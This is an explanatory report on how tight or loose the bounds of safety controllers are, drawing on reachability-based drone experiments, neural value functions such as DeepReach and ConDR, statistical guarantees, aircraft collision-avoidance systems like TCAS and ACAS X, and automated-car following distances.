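The tests covered only vertical flight. The drone had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres while following a target that alternated between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres. Fisac and colleagues assumed that forces missing from their model could accelerate the drone by up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction.

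In one flight the learning controller started with all its weights at zero, so the drone fell. At the edge of the safe set, the safety controller applied full thrust and the drone hovered just above the floor. Control then switched back and forth between the two controllers for some time, which slowed the learning because the algorithm could learn only from the effects of its own commands. After about 40 seconds the learning controller got the drone to climb, and after 60 the drone was roughly following the target. From then on the safety controller intervened only during fast descents, and the drone never crashed.

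A tighter bound would have let the drone fall slightly further before the rescue, but it wouldn't have prevented the early interruptions, because the untrained controller would otherwise have let the drone hit the floor. The guarantee in this flight covered the worst case, provided the limit of 1.5 m/s² was correct.

### A learned bound in flight

In the next experiment, the drone measured the disturbance in flight by comparing its actual acceleration with the model's prediction. A Gaussian process turned these measurements into a 95% confidence interval for each combination of height and speed, and these intervals replaced the fixed bound.

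A smaller bound shortens the distance the drone must allow for stopping, so it can descend faster near the floor.

The program computed its first learned bound from ten seconds of data and had a new safe set about two seconds later, but that set was too permissive. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the learned intervals, and an online check handed control to the safety controller, which kept the drone away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the program computed a set between the cautious original and the first learned one, and the drone went back to following its target. It eventually flew safely through states outside the original safe set, so the fixed bound had ruled out safe behaviour. Fisac and colleagues don't report how much more closely the drone then followed its target.

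The learned bound changed the guarantee from worst-case to statistical. Each interval has a 95% chance of being right at one state, but the safe set depends on many states, so the overall guarantee is weaker than 95%. If the intervals at 20 states were independent, all of them would be right only 36% of the time. The theory requires the bound to hold only along one contour of V between the drone and danger, but even that probability is hard to calculate because numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once.

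The flights therefore used a check that needs less computation. It calculates the probability that the bound is right at the drone's current state and switches to the safety controller if that probability falls too low. The check guarantees, with that probability, that the safety controller will keep V from falling at that moment, but it doesn't guarantee safety for the rest of the flight.

The check mattered most when Fisac and colleagues turned on a fan while a lighter drone was flying. The drone used a fixed bound of 2 m/s², which had amply covered the model's errors until then. The fan stood on the floor, so its effect was strongest at low altitude. Without the check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, even though the safety controller was working as designed. With the check, the drone detected the mismatch and avoided the disturbed air for the rest of the flight, so it no longer followed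 the lowest part of its target path. The experiment doesn't show whether a correct bound would have allowed some of those descents. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Reachability based safe learning with Gaussian processes* (2014), also describes a quadrotor test in which online checking kept the system safe where existing methods failed.

### Recomputing the safe set faster

The vertical model has only two state variables, so computing a new safe set takes seconds. A fuller quadrotor model has ten, too many for a single grid. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) therefore splits the model into three smaller parts, as Chen and colleagues had done. Recomputing the safe set from scratch after a change in the wind bound then took 3.1 hours. Starting from the previous result reduced this to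 22 minutes, and starting on a coarse grid before refining it reduced it to about two minutes.

These two shortcuts preserve safety, because earlier proofs show that the calculation still ends at the exact safe set or a more cautious one. If the result is more cautious, the faster update has loosened the bound. While the program recalculates, the drone has to stay in a smaller part of the old safe set where the old assumptions still hold. Herbert and colleagues call this restriction overly conservative, and the shortcuts make it end sooner. The safety guarantee remains statistical, because the wind bound is again a confidence interval from a Gaussian process.

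### Computing many safe sets in advance

Another way to adapt quickly is to prepare for different conditions before the flight. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) treats a quantity such as the disturbance bound as an extra state variable that never changes by itself. A neural network learns V for all values of that quantity together. When conditions change, the controller only has to look up V for the new conditions.

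Borquez and colleagues also varied quantities other than wind. In a simulated chase, an engine failure halved the rate at which the fleeing vehicle could turn. A safety controller that switched to the new limit narrowly avoided the pursuer, while one that kept the old limit collided with it. Training took 75 minutes, only slightly longer than training for a single limit. In another simulation, a robot predicted where a person might walk. It kept the predicted area small while the person headed straight for a known goal and enlarged it when the person swerved unexpectedly. They don't offer a formal guarantee for any of these controllers.

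Looking up the current wind is also unsafe if the wind is stronger a few metres ahead. Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, address this by treating changes over space as changes over time. A drone that flies into a windy street experiences wind that grows from second to second. Their method, Space2Time, assumes that the wind will keep growing at the latest estimated rate until it reaches a known maximum, which takes

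t = (maximum wind − current wind) / rate of increase.

If the maximum wind speed is 3 m/s and the current wind is 1 m/s and rising by 0.5 m/s every second, the wind will reach that maximum in four seconds. The safety controller lets the drone continue only while it can still get back to a refuge before then. A refuge is a place, such as the open sky above the buildings, where the drone can hold its position in any wind up to the maximum. If the wind were rising by 2 m/s every second, the drone would have only one second and would have to turn back much earlier.

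Tonkens and colleagues compared this with simpler bounds in a simulated city where the wind grew stronger towards street level. They tested each controller on 50 flights with ten goals.

| Wind that the safety controller assumed | How V was calculated | Flights with a safety violation | Average closest distance to a goal | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum, everywhere | Grid | 0% | 1.95 | Worst-case, apart from grid error |
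| The latest measured level, everywhere | Grid | 96% | 1.09 | None |
| The latest measured level, everywhere | Neural network | 90% | 1.19 | None |
| Rising at the latest measured rate | Grid | 2% | 0.78 | None |
| Rising at the latest measured rate | Neural network | 34% | 1.02 | None |

When the controller assumed a fixed maximum wind level, the drone often stayed in its starting area. Space2Time with a grid got much closer to the goals, and 49 of its 50 flights were safe, so most of the fixed bound's shortfall here came from its being looser than safety required. The drones that relied on the current wind level stayed further from the goals than Space2Time, partly because they failed early. With the grid version, they failed after an average of 415 of the 1,000 steps.

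Space2Time could keep a worst-case guarantee by always assuming the fastest possible increase in wind, but Tonkens and colleagues describe this as very conservative. The tested version lacks that guarantee because it uses measurements taken four times a second, and the wind may start to rise faster between them. It doesn't have a statistical guarantee either, because one failure in 50 flights is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 9%.

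The researchers also flew small real drones between stacks of boxes and simulated the wind by altering the position readings. A drone that looked up the current wind level crashed in four of five flights, while Space2Time had no crashes in five. These flights used neural networks because the drone model and its extra variables together had eight dimensions, too many for a grid.

### Why a neural value function isn't sound

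In the city simulation, replacing the grid with a neural network raised Space2Time's violation rate from 2% to 34%. Many of the extra violations happened outside the windy areas, and Tonkens and colleagues attribute them to errors in the learned V. They trained the network with DeepReach, a method Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021.

DeepReach trains a network to output V for any state and time. It picks random states and times, measures how badly the network's V violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the violation. It doesn't use a grid, which would grow exponentially with the number of variables, and the memory it needs depends on how complicated V is. But the violation never reaches zero everywhere, and training penalises errors in both directions equally. Where the network's V is too high, the network can classify an unsafe state as safe.

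Engineers can correct for this by treating states with a slightly positive V as unsafe too. For the braking vehicle described earlier, V is the gap left when the vehicle stops. If a network might overstate V by up to 2 metres, the vehicle must keep 27 metres from the obstacle instead of 25 at 10 m/s, and 3 metres instead of 1 at 2 m/s. The same error therefore increases the required distance by a larger proportion when the vehicle needs little room.

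The largest error is unknown, so engineers estimate it from samples. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, checked the equation at 200,000 random points and sorted the violations by size. The violation at rank 198,137 gives a limit δ that holds on at least 99% of the sampled space, with 99.9% confidence. An error of δ at every instant could build up to δT over a period of length T, so the corrected controller counts every state with V ≤ δT as unsafe. (DeepReach needs a larger shift of δ(T + 1), because its V can also exceed the current distance from failure.)

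The table shows the losses from this correction in two versions of an aircraft chase. Air3D describes the aircraft by their relative position and heading, and Air6D describes each aircraft separately. A grid solver provides the true answer for both. MADR is a version of DeepReach that also learns from simulated flights, and ConDR is the researchers' method. The figures in the last column rest on the assumption that the corrected unsafe set includes every truly unsafe state.

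| Task | Network | Unsafe states classified as safe before correction | Safe states forbidden before correction | Safe states forbidden after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | DeepReach | 0.22% | 0.59% | 3.3% |
| Air3D | MADR | 2.66% | 0.21% | 8.3% |
| Air3D | ConDR | 0.09% | 0.71% | 1.2% |
| Air6D | DeepReach | 1.23% | 0.32% | 6.0% |
| Air6D | MADR | 1.96% | 0.40% | 19% |
| Air6D | ConDR | 0.06% | 0.65% | 2.2% |

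On Air3D, DeepReach missed only one unsafe state in about 450 before correction, but the correction made it forbid more than five times as many safe states. Most of this loss occurs because the correction is loose. It treats nearly the largest violation found anywhere as if it applied everywhere, for the whole period. MADR lost more safe states than DeepReach after correction on Air3D because its largest violations were about three times as big, even though its unsafe set overlapped the true one more closely.

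Even this correction doesn't give a formal guarantee. The proof requires δ to hold at every point, and the samples support it for only 99% of them. A flight path could pass through the remaining 1%, where the error may be much larger.

### Training a network to err on the safe side

ConDR (Conservative DeepReach) is designed to make the network err toward values of V that are too low, which is the safe direction. The network's structure keeps V from exceeding the current distance from failure. ConDR then trains the network to overshoot the equation by a margin ε in the direction that lowers V, so that a small training error still leaves V too low.

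Givens and colleagues proved that the exact solution of this shifted problem, V_ε, satisfies

V_true − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V_true,

where τ is the time remaining. The right-hand inequality means that the unsafe set from V_ε always contains the true one. The left-hand inequality limits how much larger it can be. Air3D counts a separation of 0.25 or less as a collision. With ε = 0.02 and a period of 1, V_ε also forbids at most those states from which the pursuer could force the aircraft to within 0.27 of each other. This is a worst-case guarantee with a known limit on its looseness.

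The trained network only approximates V_ε, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. It violated the required inequality at 1% to 3% of sampled points, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach. Givens and colleagues trained five ConDR networks on Air3D. Four missed no unsafe states, and the fifth missed roughly 0.45% of them. ConDR therefore relies on a sampled correction, as DeepReach does, but needs a smaller one. In a nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles, the corrected ConDR controller forbids 25% of all states, and the corrected DeepReach controller forbids 38%. No exact solution to that problem is available, so we can't tell how many of the forbidden states are really unsafe.

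The researchers also used the uncorrected networks as safety controllers. Each simulated aircraft flew straight until V fell to zero or below, and then the safety controller took over. The Air3D and Air6D flights began in states that the grid solver had classified as safe, and the pursuer always turned towards its target.

| Task | Collisions without a safety controller | Collisions with DeepReach | Collisions with ConDR |
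|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Air6D | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Three vehicles, nine dimensions | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 dimensions | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

ConDR took control about as often as DeepReach in the first three tasks, so its lower collision rates there didn't come from intervening more. With the quadrotor, it intervened in 1.4% of steps, compared with 0.6% for DeepReach. The starting states in the last two tasks might already have been unsafe, so some of those collisions may have been unavoidable. On Air3D, raising the threshold on V also brought DeepReach and MADR to zero collisions, but they then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR.

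The margin ε can also compensate for errors in the model. Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the fleeing aircraft slower by the same percentage, without adjusting the safety controller to match. Collision rates stayed roughly constant until the change in speed was about equal to ε, so a network with ε = 0.05 tolerated a change of around 5%. Larger margins also reduced the overlap between the computed and true unsafe sets, roughly in proportion to ε. Choosing ε therefore involves the same tradeoff as choosing a disturbance bound.

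Extreme caution made the system less safe as well as more restricted. When the researchers removed the part of the training objective that keeps V from falling too low, the network classified every state as unsafe. The safety controller was then always in charge, and 34.8% of the Air3D flights ended in a collision, about twice the rate with no safety controller. This is probably because the controller steers by how V varies between states, and a V that is low everywhere gives it little useful direction.

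### What the statistical guarantees promise

All the controllers above start from equations of motion. Without these, engineers can estimate a forward reachable set from recorded or simulated runs. According to *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026), the strongest guarantee available from such data alone is that, with confidence 1 − β, the estimated set misses at most a share ε of future runs. Methods that use some knowledge of the system's structure can give tighter sets, but the data they need grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

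Dietrich and colleagues compare three ways to obtain this guarantee. The holdout method leaves the estimated set unchanged. Engineers collect fresh runs, count how many end outside the set, and calculate the highest miss rate consistent with that count. If none of 10,000 runs ends outside, for example, they can say with 99.9% confidence that the set misses less than 0.07% of runs.

Conformal prediction adjusts the reachable set to achieve a chosen miss rate, the share of runs that end outside the set. Engineers score each fresh run by how far outside or inside the set it ends, then move the boundary to the score that gives that rate. The standard guarantee holds only on average over the samples they might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a set with a higher miss rate. A stricter version adds a confidence level that the particular set they obtained meets the chosen rate.

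Scenario optimization looks for the smallest set that contains all the sampled runs, except a few that it may discard. It can use the same data to design the set and certify it, whereas the other two methods need to be given a set. The version that Dietrich and colleagues study requires the problem to be convex in the set's parameters.

In tests on a chaotic oscillator, the holdout method gave slightly tighter bounds than conformal prediction. With 1,500 fresh runs and a one-in-a-billion chance of error, it bounded the miss rate at 2.26%, compared with 2.80% for conformal prediction. With 15,000 runs, the bounds were 0.73% and 0.84%. Conformal prediction did worse because it requires engineers to fix the miss rate before they see the data. To use the number of misses they observe, they have to correct for every number they might have observed, which loosens the bound.

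Dietrich and colleagues report that Lin and Bansal made this mistake in 2024, when they used conformal prediction to verify neural reachable sets. Lin and Bansal set the miss rate from the observed number of violations, so their stated guarantee was too strong. The sampled limit for ConDR draws on the same work but avoids the error, because the rank of 198,137 depends only on the sample size and on percentages chosen in advance.

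With little data, the choice of method also affects the size of the set. Dietrich and colleagues allowed a miss rate of 5% and started with a set of volume about 19.5, which was already more accurate than that required. With 1,047 runs, conformal prediction reduced the volume by 3.2 and scenario optimization reduced it by 0.2. The smaller set from conformal prediction would leave a drone more room to move, but its actual miss rate could be up to 5 points above the target, while scenario optimization kept the miss rate within 5% at the stated confidence. With 72,347 runs, both methods reduced the volume by 2.6 and produced nearly identical sets.

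All three guarantees assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the samples. If Fisac and colleagues had certified their drone with thousands of flights in still air, the certificate would no longer have applied once they turned on the fan.

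## Evidence from aircraft and automated vehicles in service

Few of the safety systems in service on aircraft and cars have been proved safe. Engineers tuned the collision avoidance systems on airliners and fighter jets through simulations and flight tests, and nobody has proved that they prevent every collision. ACAS X, the planned successor to the airliner system, is a partial exception because researchers have proved when its advice is safe in a simplified model. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules for automated cars, has a proof that relies on assumptions about how hard cars brake.

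Field data rarely show how loose a safety bound is. An alert that turns out to be unnecessary may still have been a reasonable response to a real risk, for example if the other pilot levelled off but might have kept climbing. To measure looseness, investigators would need to know how often such encounters end in a collision when nobody intervenes, and collisions are too rare for that. The best available evidence comes from counts of alerts, simulations based on recorded flights, and accident investigations.

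### Needless alerts in TCAS II

Large passenger aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II. It issues traffic advisories, which warn pilots that another aircraft may be a threat, and resolution advisories, which instruct them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS chooses a manoeuvre. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and estimates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If the time and the distance are both small, it compares a climb with a descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then chooses the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough room.

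The straight-line projection causes many needless alerts. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute and will level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. When it is 1,200 feet below, the projection puts both aircraft at the same height 24 seconds later. TCAS has no information about the planned level-off, so it may issue an advisory even though the aircraft are following a normal procedure.

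Kochenderfer and colleagues wrote their article at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped develop TCAS and was monitoring its performance. In more than four years of US records, 51% of resolution advisories occurred when pilots were using visual separation with the aircraft 500 feet apart vertically. Another 15% occurred in airport traffic patterns and 12% on approaches to parallel runways. In some situations, more than 80% of alerts came during normal procedures that posed no collision risk. The problem has grown with traffic. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2025) quotes its researcher James Kuchar as saying that planes now fly close together more often than when engineers designed the system in the 1980s.

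### How ACAS X changed the logic

ACAS X replaces the hand-written rules with a table of scores. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each alert. A program works backwards from the moment of a possible collision and calculates which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each state. This resembles solving a shield's safety game, except that the program weights outcomes by their probability instead of assuming the worst case.

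Unlike TCAS, ACAS X may delay its advisory when two aircraft are at nearly the same height until it is clear which one will end up higher. An earlier advisory could be unnecessary or send the pilot the wrong way.

Kochenderfer and colleagues ran TCAS and ACAS X on the same simulated encounters. ACAS X had a 40% lower overall alert rate than TCAS. It also reduced the risk of a near collision by 47%, from about 9.0% of the risk without any system to about 4.8%. The table shows the number of alerts in three kinds of routine encounter.

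| Encounter | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet of vertical separation | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| 1,000 feet of vertical separation | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

A better model of the encounter reduced both alerts and risk, so many of TCAS's extra alerts did not improve safety. The exception also came from the model, because the designers had not included parallel approaches in it and ACAS X treated them as more threatening than they were.

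These figures describe an early version. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson) describes later work to make the advice more acceptable to pilots. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), gives more recent figures from FAA studies, which found a 20% improvement in safety and 65% fewer alerts. The studies may have used different encounters, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

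### Comparing ACAS X with proved safe regions

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out when ACAS X's advice is provably safe. They counted two aircraft as too close if they came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each advisory, they wrote a formula for the reachable set, which covers every path the advised aircraft might take if its pilot obeyed within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration. The advisory is safe if none of these paths brings the other aircraft too close. They checked the proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant velocity.

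They then compared the formula with a development version of ACAS X. In about 15 billion (roughly 8%) of the 196 billion states where no advisory was yet active, the system's advice failed the safety condition although another advisory would have met it.

Most of these conflicts were not dangerous. The condition required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary, to avoid disturbing the pilot too soon. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for one later advisory, they found between 32 million and 899 million conflicts in 648 billion states (at most 0.14%), depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. A filter that enforced the original condition would have overridden a lot of advice that ACAS X could safely have corrected later.

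Even the second condition is loose, because it requires the later advisory to be fixed at the start, whereas ACAS X selects it based on how the pilot has responded. Some of the remaining conflicts may therefore be harmless too.

But the comparison also found bad advice. In one case, an aircraft was climbing at 1,980 feet a minute towards another that was 20 seconds away, 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet a minute. Without advice, the first aircraft would have climbed 660 feet while the other descended 500, so it would have passed 560 feet above. ACAS X told the pilot not to climb. A pilot who obeyed at once would have levelled off after about 70 feet and passed within about 30 feet of the other aircraft's height, unless a later advisory corrected the mistake. The ACAS X team had found the same problem in simulations and was already working on it.

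Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a test of ACAS X, not a verification. They checked only the states stored in the table, while the real system also interpolates between those states. They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions.

### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots may fly close to the ground on purpose, so a cautious safety system could prevent the aircraft from doing its job. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, the goal was to improve safety without interfering with the pilot or reducing the aircraft's performance.

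This is possible because the system acts late. Suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second, and can recover with a pull of 5 g. Ignoring the time needed to roll upright, it loses about 300 metres of height while recovering, so the system can wait until the jet is about 300 metres above the ground. If engineers cautiously assumed a pull of only 3 g, the system would have to allow about 600 metres and act more than two seconds earlier. It would then interrupt some dives from which the pilot was about to pull out safely.

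A warning has the same drawback, because it must come early enough for the pilot to react. Allowing two seconds for the reaction would add about 280 metres to the 300. A warning also works only if the pilot acts on it. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* argues that large further reductions in accidents require a system that can fly the aircraft out of danger itself.

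Testers checked whether the system interfered with normal missions as well as whether it failed to prevent crashes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one series of test flights included 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries. The Air Force installed the system on F-16s in 2014, and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020. Popular Science reports that two of the pilots saved that year had lost consciousness, so a warning alone would almost certainly not have saved them.

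The saves show that a system designed to avoid interfering with the pilot can still prevent crashes. But the number of saves doesn't measure how tight the system's predictions are, because it leaves out needless recoveries and crashes that the system failed to prevent.

### Following distances for automated cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has a more explicit bound. One of its rules sets the minimum distance between two cars in the same lane:

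d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here *v* is the speed of the following car, *w* is the speed of the car in front, and *ρ* is the following car's response time. The rule assumes that the following car might accelerate at up to *a* during the response time and then brakes at *b* or harder, while the car in front brakes at up to *B*. If the formula gives a negative number, the required distance is zero.

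Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The following car covers 31.5 metres while responding, speeds up to 33 m/s and then needs another 136 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 56 metres. The required distance is therefore about 111 metres.

With a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 1 m/s² and *b* = 6 m/s², the distance falls to about 36 metres. The table shows the effect of each change and the resulting traffic flow in one lane, if every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required distance.

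| Change from the first set of assumptions | Distance | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 111 m | 930 |
| Acceleration of 1 m/s² instead of 3 | 94 m | 1,090 |
| Response time of 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 83 m | 1,230 |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 66 m | 1,520 |
| All three | 36 m | 2,610 |

These numbers come from the formula and not from road data. Real traffic also includes lane changes and cars that follow other rules.

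The formula gives the shortest distance that prevents a collision in the worst case under its assumptions, so any looseness must come from the assumptions. If a car can always brake at 6 m/s², assuming 4 reduces the flow by almost 40% for no benefit. But if it can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, a car that uses the last row's assumptions leaves only 36 metres when it needs 75. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (2022)* says the values depend on traffic laws, regional customs and vehicle specifications, so cars in different places could have the same proof and very different margins.

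Excessive distances can also cause unnecessary braking. *Slow Down, Move Over (2023)* explains that a car may accelerate or brake freely while it has enough room, but must carry out a prescribed response when it doesn't. On a busy road, other drivers would probably move into a 111-metre gap, and the car would then have to slow down to restore the distance.

The safe following distance can be shorter if the calculation includes more ways to avoid a collision. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving (2020)* allows cars to swerve as well as brake, and proves that a group of vehicles stays safe if each one keeps the new distance. Cars can follow more closely at high speeds, but at low speeds they use the RSS distance. The distance can shrink further if a car also has the positions of the two vehicles ahead. The guarantee still covers the worst case, but it now depends on cars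 being able to swerve.

### When needless alerts cost safety

Frequent needless interventions can lead people to ignore a safety system, switch it off or restrict when it may act. The clearest case is TCAS, which designers restricted so that it gives no resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent. The NTSB explains that aircraft waiting to take off used to trigger advisories in aircraft about to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which could reduce these alerts, but nobody adjusted the limit.

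On January 29, 2025, a passenger jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter at about 300 feet, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. TCAS had given the jet's crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds earlier, but the airline trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The jet was too low for TCAS to issue a resolution advisory. The NTSB concluded that the crew would probably have followed one, and that doing so might have prevented the collision.

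ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, has the same altitude limits and would not have issued a resolution advisory either. When investigators simulated the accident with advisories allowed down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. The limits were an old way to prevent needless alerts, but in this accident they blocked a useful one. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes other causes too, including a helicopter route that passed directly beneath the path of landing aircraft.

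The simulation doesn't show how many nuisance alerts a lower limit would cause. There could be many, because planes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, describes the existing limits as a tradeoff to minimise nuisance alerts. ACAS X may allow a better tradeoff if it can distinguish threats from normal traffic more accurately, but no aircraft was using ACAS Xa in regular operation when the NTSB published its report in January 2026.

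The evidence that pilots themselves stop trusting TCAS is weaker. Crews can select a mode that turns off resolution advisories, and Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that confusing advice could make pilots mistrust the system. In a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, one pilot followed a controller's instructions to descend although TCAS had told the crew to climb. But Kochenderfer and colleagues don't attribute that decision to earlier false alarms, and the crew in Washington never received an advisory.

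In February 2026, the NTSB asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing airliners and to study whether its altitude limits could safely be lowered (NTSB, 2026). It also asked for air traffic controllers to get better collision alerts that reflect how serious each conflict is. A later bill would require that study, but the NTSB objected that the bill would not fully implement the recommendations. In July, the board's chair was still calling for action (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).
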